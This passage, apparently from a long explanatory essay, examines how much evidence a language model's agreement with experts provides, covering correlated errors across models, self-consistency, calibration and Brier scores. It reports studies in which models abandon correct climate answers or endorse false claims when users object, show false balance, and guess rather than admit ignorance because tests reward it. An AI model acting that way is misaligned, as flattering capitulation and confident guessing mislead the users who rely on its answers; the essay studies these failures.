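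Goldman's answer relies on Bayes' rule. When expert X believes a hypothesis H, the odds of H change by a factor equal to the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. When Y believes H too, the odds change by a second factor:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the odds are the same as with X's opinion alone. If Y adopts 80% of X's true opinions and 80% of the false ones, both probabilities are 0.8 and Y's agreement still adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

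Suppose a hypothesis H starts at even odds and an expert X is right 70% of the time. If X believes H, its probability rises to 70%. Agreement from a reflector, who endorses whatever X believes, leaves it at 70%. Agreement from an independent expert as good as X raises it to 84%. Agreement from a critic who endorses 90% of X's true opinions and 60% of the false ones raises it to 78%.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's agreement with a first can add evidence. The second expert may reach the same conclusion independently, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or the second expert may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections that the first never considered, and find that they fail. Scientists often do one or the other, so a layperson has some reason to be impressed when nearly all of them agree. When opinion is more evenly split, the smaller group's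 view can be stronger evidence if its members are more reliable and more independent. Goldman would not side with creationists, for example, even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can matter through their choice of whom to follow. A newcomer who sees that most residents of a town use the same mechanic learns something about that mechanic, even if no resident could diagnose an engine problem. Goldman's formula can allow for this, since people who choose their mechanic by results are more likely to follow a good one. But fewer followers are then non-discriminating than the guru example suggests.

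Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that it is hard to find a kind of dependence on others that would make a genuine expert's opinion worthless as evidence. Experts who rely on a colleague normally monitor whether the colleague is trustworthy and would notice some mistakes, and someone who would notice none is hardly giving an expert opinion.

Zach Barnett's *Belief dependence* (2019) focuses on whether one should have expected the agreement in advance, rather than on who influenced whom. If it was certain that twenty thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one thinker's belief. This test covers people who have never met but learned from the same flawed textbook. It also suits language models, whose influence on one another is hard to trace.

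### When does a consensus reflect knowledge?

A whole field can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956 leading geneticists drafted a consensus report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They concealed their major disagreements about safe doses because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

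Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, uses this case to show why consensus alone proves little. Experts may also agree on a truth by luck, or share a prejudice that keeps leading them to the same error. Tucker, in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, had treated shared knowledge as one hypothesis about why a group agrees, which has to compete with others. Miller likewise holds that a consensus is probably based on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and gives three conditions for this:

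- Social calibration: the parties use the same standards of evidence, formalism and basic categories, so they mean the same thing by the claim they accept.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: the consensus rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree.
- Social diversity: the people who agree come from different social groups, which makes a common interest or prejudice a less likely explanation.

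A consensus can meet each condition to varying degrees, and it can exist despite a few dissenters. Miller's example is the consensus that HIV causes AIDS, a claim that a handful of scientists reject.

The second condition concerns the evidence behind a consensus, so counting the experts who agree cannot show whether the consensus meets it. A consensus on disc surgery that rested on one weak trial would fail this condition, however many surgeons agreed.

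### What a model's agreement adds

Suppose a model's training text states the experts' view thousands of times and the model repeats it. If the experts were wrong, the text would be much the same, and so would the model's answer. This makes the model close to a non-discriminating reflector of the experts, and its answer gives a reader who already knows their view no further reason to believe it.

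The answer is still useful to other readers as a report of expert opinion. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions of a field, such as whether a drug works, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. A model can answer the secondary questions well without offering independent support on the primary ones. It could offer independent support by reanalysing a trial's data or checking each step of a proof, as long as it would have reported a different result if the experts had made a mistake. A model's agreement is therefore stronger evidence if the model sometimes contradicts experts for good reasons.

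A second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

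Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so students who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Models can also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of those cases the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, and most of the 160 questions that every model got wrong had a sound key.

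In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error patterns but independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When Kohli had the models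 reason step by step, their errors became more correlated.

Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth about twice as much as the panel of models on three such sets of questions. The comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answer and some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, since the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent ones on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

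Choosing models from different companies looks like an obvious remedy, but in Kohli's panel it barely helped. The correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger drop in correlation may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

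*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because both would accept 4% even if their errors were uncorrelated. Gorbett and colleagues, who used probes to read the models' verdicts, measured such a drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A user choosing a second model may therefore do better to look for accuracy than for a different maker.

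Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no answer key. Two models each get two separate questions, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses models that consistently answer both questions wrong, as they would with a firm misconception.

How often all models fail on the same question depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that all the models tested failed together on about 5% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But those questions are multiple-choice, so one of the 52 may pick the right option by luck. A user would also still have to work out which model to believe.

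### One model, many voices

Some systems run the same question through a single model several times and treat matching answers as a sign of reliability. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) tested this on a medical system that draws eight answers from one model. If the answers differ, the system searches for evidence and repeats the question until they match or eight rounds have passed. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

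| Question set | All eight answers matched in the first round | Matching answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On the expert-level set, the whole system did little better than guessing, yet the model's eight answers were unanimous on more than a quarter of the questions. Larger models would presumably make fewer errors, but any model can have the same problem, since one misconception from training can produce all eight answers. Agreement reached after several rounds was no more reliable. On MedQA, 58% of the answers that converged in the fourth round were wrong. Harder questions take longer to converge, and the instructions for later rounds also pushed the model towards convergence.

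Wang and colleagues then challenged each unanimous answer with documents that might support a different one. The majority abandoned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones, depending on the question set. Without the documents, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed no answers, so the content of the evidence mattered. Surviving the challenge is weak evidence that an answer is right, because most wrong answers survived too. At these rates, discarding the answers that changed would reduce the error rate on MedQA only from 13.4% to about 11% or 12%.

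Telling a model to answer as a particular expert does not create a real second opinion either. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, wrote personas for two experts who were classifying what tutors say to pupils, basing each persona on the expert's doctoral thesis. Four models then labelled 825 remarks under each persona and with no persona. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between about 0.68 and 0.90 when comparing the same model's labels under different personas, and between 0.48 and 0.64 when comparing different models' labels under the same persona.

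GPT-4o gave 715 of the 825 remarks (87%) the same label under both personas, but only about 44% of those labels matched the two experts' consensus. A reader who mistook the personas for two experts might have concluded from their agreement that the labels were mostly right.

### When experts work with models

Experts' agreement may become less independent if they all use the same models. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) consider how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could use AI to find literature, assess and summarise it, and explain the reports to readers. They describe four possible futures, without predicting any of them. In one, AI agents screen new papers and update draft chapters, and IPCC authors mainly verify the results. In another, the public trusts AI so much that outside groups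 publish rival "shadow" assessments, and IPCC authors have to justify departing from the AI version. In the other two, distrust of AI leads to restrictions or a public backlash.

Buck and colleagues do not measure how any of this would affect the authors' independence, but Goldman's two routes suggest two ways it could be reduced. If one model selects the papers and drafts the findings, fewer authors reach a finding separately. If reviewers then use the same model to look for faults, they are likely to miss the faults that it missed when drafting. As an invented example, if a chapter has fifteen authors and working from the same draft raises the correlation of their errors from 0.1 to 0.4, the effective number of independent authors falls from 6.3 to 2.3. Miller's second condition could also fail without anyone noticing, if several lines of evidence seemed to agree because one tool had summarised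 them all in the same way.

AI could also make a consensus more diverse. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native speakers of English needed 91% more time to read papers, and suggest that translation could help them take part. Multilingual search could bring in studies that English-speaking authors overlook. A model that finds an error every author missed would improve the assessment even if all the authors used that model.

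It probably matters a lot when the authors consult the model. The IPCC's guidance already suggests that they write down their own assessments before any group discussion, and they could do the same before reading a model's draft. If they then used the model as a critic, readers could see which judgements it had changed. The panel could test the effect by having some authors rate the evidence before seeing the draft and others after. If the second group's ratings were closer together but no more accurate, the draft would have produced agreement without adding evidence.

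## How often do models give the experts' answer, and do they keep to it when a user objects?

Climate science is convenient for testing whether models give the experts' answer, because researchers can compare a model's replies with the IPCC's reports. Many people also believe climate myths and repeat them to models. A model is a dependable guide to expert opinion only if it gives the experts' answer to a neutral question and keeps to it when a user disagrees.

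### Accuracy on climate questions

In November 2026 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, and University College London (UCL) presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate Information?* at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye. Their researchers tested up to 33 leading models on nine climate and environmental datasets, two of which they built for the study. The table combines figures from three news reports: Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) and InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026).

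| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Textbook-style questions about climate science | 88–96% for the best models |
| The effect of a single policy, such as a coal tax, on global temperature by 2100 | Up to 94.5% |
| Whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim | 71–77% for the strongest models |
| Whether two policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects added up | 33.8% on average (33.3% by guessing) |

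On textbook questions, the best models gave the experts' answer about nine times in ten. Climate scientists judged their longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work, according to *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026).

The models did worse when they had to judge a piece of evidence. Some of the shortfall may be due to the answer key, since competent people often disagree about whether a finding supports a claim. Cochrane's reviewers grade whole bodies of evidence, which is a much more complex task, so even a high score would not have shown that a model could do their work.

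For the policy questions, the researchers took the right answers from En-ROADS, a computer simulation of how policies affect emissions, energy use and warming. Policies can overlap. For example, a carbon tax and a wind power subsidy may displace some of the same coal, so together they cut emissions by less than the sum of their separate effects. The models' average score of 33.8% shows that a model can correctly state the effect of each policy and still give useless answers about their combined effect, which a user impressed by its textbook answers might not expect. The score doesn't establish that the models were guessing, because a model that always chose the same option would also score about a third if the three answers were equally common. It is also weak evidence about agreement with experts, since few experts will have published an answer for most pairs of policies.

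Accuracy also depended on the language of the question. The researchers tested five of the models in 13 languages. Global Issues gives averages of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili, with Spanish, French and Portuguese close to English. The models were therefore wrong nearly twice as often in Swahili as in English (21.7% compared with 11.4%). Models have much less text to learn from in Swahili than in English.

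### What happened when users objected

In another part of the study, the researchers objected in three stages to correct answers from 15 models. The simulated user first simply disagreed, then claimed to be an expert, and finally presented made-up evidence. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. All 15 models gave up some correct answers, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

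Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. By that reckoning, plain disagreement accounted for about 25 to 28 points of the drop, and the claimed expertise and fabricated evidence together for only another six or seven. However, the later stages had fewer answers left to change, because the models had already given up the ones that were easiest to shift.

Some news reports made the result sound worse than it was. Kitson wrote that eight out of ten models changed their responses, but that figure is a share of the changed answers. Heath wrote that every model gave up on providing correct answers after repeated prompting, but a fall of 31 to 35 points means roughly two-thirds of the correct answers remained.

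Withdrawing a third of correct answers when users object is still serious, because it makes a withdrawal nearly useless to the user as a sign that the answer was wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and users object to every answer. If it withdraws a third of its right answers and all of its wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it will withdraw 30 that were right and 10 that were wrong, so 75% of the answers it withdraws are correct.

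In that example, the model always withdraws its mistakes, which is optimistic. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no content, such as asking whether the model is sure, led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. But when researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven older models, four, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors every time they had a second try, according to University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026). Whether a second try helps probably depends on whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly the first time.

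The UNESCO–UCL report does not give results by model for the pressure experiment, so users can't learn from it how the product they use behaved. Illingworth (2026) pointed this out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* and ran a small test of the same kind in December. The test used three false claims about climate change in 27 conversations, nine each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. ChatGPT, used free and without a login, stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist.

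Nine conversations per product is too few to establish a rate. A model that gave way in 28% of conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not giving way in any of nine independent ones. But when ChatGPT lapsed, the timing differed from the UNESCO–UCL pattern, in which most concessions came at the first objection. The lapse was also mild, since a model can stop calling a claim false without endorsing it.

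### When the doubt comes with the question

A user can also express doubt from the start, for example by asking whether climate change is real and adding that it seems overblown. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether this pushes models into false balance, which means presenting a settled question as though experts were divided on it. Cheon asked three small, freely downloadable models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others stated a common myth as the user's own view. Cheon varied the rest of the message so that the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 replies.

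None of the models moved away from the consensus on climate change. A judge that scored the replies for false balance from 0 to 3 found almost none at any level of user scepticism, so Cheon used a finer measure, the rate of phrases that assert the consensus. This rate nearly tripled in Llama, from 0.066 with the neutral user to 0.185 with the strongly sceptical one. It rose by 0.054 in Qwen and hardly changed in Mistral.

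Counting phrases is a crude way to measure firmness, since a model may mention the consensus more often only because the user has raised it. Cheon therefore had a judge compare pairs of Llama's replies to the same item. The judge found the reply to the strong sceptic firmer in 63.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if scepticism made no difference. So Llama probably did become somewhat firmer.

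Llama corrected sceptical users less firmly on vaccines than on climate. Its rate of assertive phrases rose by 0.133 when the user repeated a climate myth but fell by 0.050 when the user repeated a vaccine myth. This need not mean that Llama agreed with the vaccine myth. Qwen, by contrast, treated vaccine facts much as it treated climate facts. A developer who had tested Llama only on climate questions would have missed the problem.

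Cheon also ran five-turn conversations in which the user grew steadily more sceptical and ended with conspiracy theories. Llama's average firmness score barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of established facts weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Perhaps the model is firmer when it has a specific claim to rebut. Qwen's average fell by 0.22 and Mistral's rose by 0.17. These figures rest on few items, and Cheon offers them as a sign that single exchanges can mislead, not as estimates of how much.

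The paper's title refers to Mistral, which Cheon concludes seemed steady because it hardly registered the user's doubt. A probe could tell from the activations of Llama and Qwen whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical every time, but on Mistral it was right only 72% of the time. The conclusion is plausible, but judging by the margins of error, each of these accuracies seems to rest on only about 50 cases. A successful probe may also be detecting the sceptical wording rather than any representation of what the user believes.

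### Why the results differ

Model size does not explain why Cheon's models stood firm and UNESCO's gave way. Cheon's models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) are older and much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and newer models generally yield less, so Cheon's should have given way more. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) put 60 models through scripted conversations in which a user pressed them for four turns. Models that scored higher on a public index of capability gave way less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 in one set of conversations and −0.69 in another (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Only two of the nine scripts concerned a false fact, one of them the claim that 5 × 9 is 54. The others involved requests such as a fake doctor's note or praise for a reckless plan. Capability and release date are so closely correlated that Parikh could not say which of them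 matters.

The timing of the doubt may explain part of the difference. In Cheon's single exchanges, the user expressed doubt before the model had answered, so it had no answer to take back, while the UNESCO–UCL researchers always objected to an answer already given. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that stating a false belief led all three models tested to give some wrong answers that matched it. One model, Doubao, kept almost the same overall rate of correct answers when it reasoned before replying. The questions came from real online searches, and training text is likely to contain far fewer rebuttals of a stray false belief than of a famous climate myth.

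How easily the model can check the claim seems to matter more. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models neutral questions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They then pushed a wrong answer, or a stance on an open-ended question, for three more turns. On simple facts, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. Twelve of these facts were clinical ones about mental health, and no model adopted the wrong answer in more than 5.8% of its conversations about them. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when a single clue was enough to refute the user and 48.0% when the refutation took 12 or 16 clues.

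Most of these concessions came when models did not reliably know the answer. On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% of conversations about those they could not. When the researchers gave two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as much reasoning as possible, neither adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle or equation. A model that cannot work out the answer has some reason to defer to a user who sounds certain, but it would do better to say that it doesn't know.

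If the same holds for climate questions, models should rarely give up the claim that carbon dioxide is driving the warming, but often give up a judgement about what a particular piece of evidence shows. The UNESCO–UCL fall of 31 to 35 points would then come mostly from harder questions. This is a guess, which the researchers could test by sorting the changed answers by type of question. The University of Arizona results fit it, since all seven models were more easily misled on obscure topics. The endorsements of false claims about carbon dioxide fit it less well, because carbon dioxide's role in the warming is about as easy to look up as any fact in climate science.

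The wording of the objection made little difference in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Across all their tasks, which included policy disputes and personal choices as well as questions with a right answer, simply repeating the user's position succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, appeals to authority and other fallacies in 12.9%, and emotional appeals in 13.2%. Of the positions that models had adopted by the end, 84% first appeared after the first push, which is close to the UNESCO–UCL figure of eight in ten. Whether the user offers a specific alternative does seem to matter. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15–34%. Reasoning does not always prevent such reversals. In the same study, o3, an older reasoning model, reversed correct judgements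 in 18% of trials.

The studies also count different things as giving way. Yang and colleagues counted only conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's answer, which excluded models that became vague or that gave way and then recovered. Counting an endorsement at any point would have raised the overall rate from 13.2% to 16.5%. Measured accuracy can also fall when a model only stops committing to an answer, as ChatGPT did in Illingworth's test. Results also depend on when researchers measure them, because some models in the Arizona study went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement.

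Because the tests differ so much in design, product rankings don't carry over well from one to another. Gemini held firm in Illingworth's test and ChatGPT did not, but a researcher writing in Stuff, who had pressed chatbots with falsehoods about films and novels, found ChatGPT more resistant than Gemini. Claude did well in both tests. Users have more control over how they ask. If they ask neutrally and leave out their own answer, the model has no user opinion to agree with. An explicit instruction can also help. In the study of Chinese models, telling Qwen not to be sycophantic raised its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points.

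### False balance and overstatement

A model can misreport a settled question without any pressure from the user. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a question about climate change by presenting scientific findings alongside the claims of people who deny the danger, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. Grok's reply to a reporter described climate change as a serious threat but added that "its immediacy depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". Another of its answers criticized extreme rhetoric on both sides.

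Most of those statements are defensible individually. Effects do differ by region, and few scientists expect climate change to kill everyone. But arranged this way, the statements suggest that the truth is halfway between climate scientists and their opponents. The same arrangement would suit a question that divides experts, as many questions in economics do. To avoid false balance, a model has to distinguish questions on which experts agree from those on which they don't.

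Models can also change their answers depending on who the user appears to be. The campaign group Global Witness asked chatbots about climate change using different invented personas, as The Nerve reported in *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025). ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent between personas, and Grok gave false information and conspiracy theories to a user who appeared to distrust science. These results may not hold for later versions. Grok 4.3 was one of the eight models that almost never abandoned a simple fact in the tests by Yang and colleagues, although those tests did not use personas of this kind.

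Models can also be more confident than the experts, an error that attracts less attention. Tamang's *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* describes a study in which researchers asked several GPT models how confident they were in each of a set of statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models were generally more confident than the IPCC, and the gap widened when the researchers asked them to answer as a climate scientist. Lacombe and colleagues had found the same tendency toward overconfidence in 2023.

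Tamang interprets the result as exaggeration of climate impacts, and *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on the same work, describes it similarly. But the researchers measured confidence, which the IPCC keeps separate from the size of an effect. A model that is too sure of a statement about crop losses has not necessarily predicted larger losses than the IPCC. It may be overconfident about everything, including reassuring findings. Researchers could test this by adding IPCC statements that some impact is small or absent. If the models were too confident in those as well, the problem would be general overconfidence rather than a bias towards alarm.

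## Do models know how sure to be?

A language model needs to judge both how reliable its own knowledge is and how settled the evidence is. A doctor does the first when telling a patient "I'm not certain, so let me check" and the second when saying "I'm certain that nobody knows". A model may have one ability without the other. For example, it might judge well how often its own answers are right, yet not know that Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence on flight stockings and swelling as low.

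### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a weather forecaster, an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on.

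Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer 80% confidence. Model B gives 50 answers 100% confidence, and all are right. It gives the other 50 answers 60% confidence, and 30 of those are right. Model C gives every answer 95% confidence. A and B are both calibrated and C is overconfident, but only B's confidence levels help the user decide which answers to check.

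The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and this kind of discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Model B scores 0.12 and model C about 0.18.

A model cannot improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating or by being too modest. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is

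*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". An ordinary exam mark is not proper, because it takes no account of how sure the candidate was.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they compute a probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter is a natural measure of the model's confidence. This measure works less well for sentences, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 40% and "It's Canberra" 35%, its total probability for Canberra is at least 75%, much higher than the probability of either wording.

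A second method is to ask the model how sure it is. The model generates this reply the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the reply is not guaranteed to match the model's accuracy. An early study was *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Lacombe and colleagues' summary, models were poor at judging whether their own answers were true, but improved after seeing up to 20 worked examples. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a given question.

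Researchers can also ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured this variation by meaning instead of wording. A program first sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

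*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. If a model names Australia's capital ten times, each time in different words, and eight answers mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. It would be 0 if all ten meant Canberra and 3.32 if each named a different city. Grouping the answers by wording would give 3.32 in every case. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than token probabilities did, and it requires no further training of the model.

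The method is meant to catch confabulations, wrong answers that a model makes up more or less arbitrarily. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Anyone who saw all three answers would have known not to trust them. But sampling cannot reveal a misconception that a model repeats every time, like the unanimous wrong answers on medical questions in *Unanimously Wrong*.

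SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times. The answers kept changing* describes a study in which researchers led by a Washington State University researcher asked ChatGPT each true-or-false question ten times. For several questions, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Users normally ask a question once, so they would not see this variation and would get a definite answer that was no more reliable than chance.

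### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which penalises a model least, on average, when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues extend this to whole statements. If a model gives too much probability, overall, to the statements it rates as likely, then shrinking those probabilities by the same small factor and raising the others to compensate would lower the penalty. Training makes many small adjustments that lower the penalty, so it should remove this mismatch. The proof covers a single cut-off between likely and unlikely statements, so it does not establish full calibration, which requires a match at every level of confidence.

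OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit the theory. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its token probabilities overconfident. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If it chooses A with probability *q*, its expected score is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = 1. The model therefore learns to choose A every time, and its token probabilities no longer reflect the 30% chance that A is wrong. Developers could avoid this by having the model state its confidence and basing the reward on the Brier score of that confidence.

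Pretraining calibrates a model to text, not to the truth. The two match for exam questions, because the answer printed after an exam question is usually right, but they can differ where a myth is popular.

### Why a calibrated predictor makes things up

A model that predicts text well will state falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors. Suppose a model has learned that obituaries give a date of birth but has no information about one person's birthday. The best prediction spreads the probability over all the dates in the year, which accurately reflects the missing information. But whichever date the model then writes will almost certainly be wrong, and the sentence will read just like one that gives a correct date.

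Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. Imagine a test that mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The share of errors in the model's own output is then at least

2 × (share of the test it sorts wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make and δ measures its miscalibration. For an unknown birthday, the sorting is no better than chance, so half of it is wrong. False dates also far outnumber valid answers. If the model is calibrated, the bound is therefore close to 100%.

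The theory also predicts which facts models will get wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed. The more items appear only once, the more must be missing from the sample. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Invented references to books and articles fit the theory less well, because most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that neural networks are a poor way to store titles compared with a database.

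None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything. Kalai and colleagues even say that a model should be poorly calibrated after post-training, meaning that it should admit its ignorance instead of reproducing the spread of dates found in text. Such a model could still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, with stated confidence that matches its accuracy.

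### Why most tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so they tend to select the versions that guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit.

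Two OpenAI models show how misleading the scores can be. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the research, gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points, although it made almost three times as many errors.

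The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for errors, which the instructions state openly. If examiners want an answer only when the model is more than *t* sure, they should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6. Several exams for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

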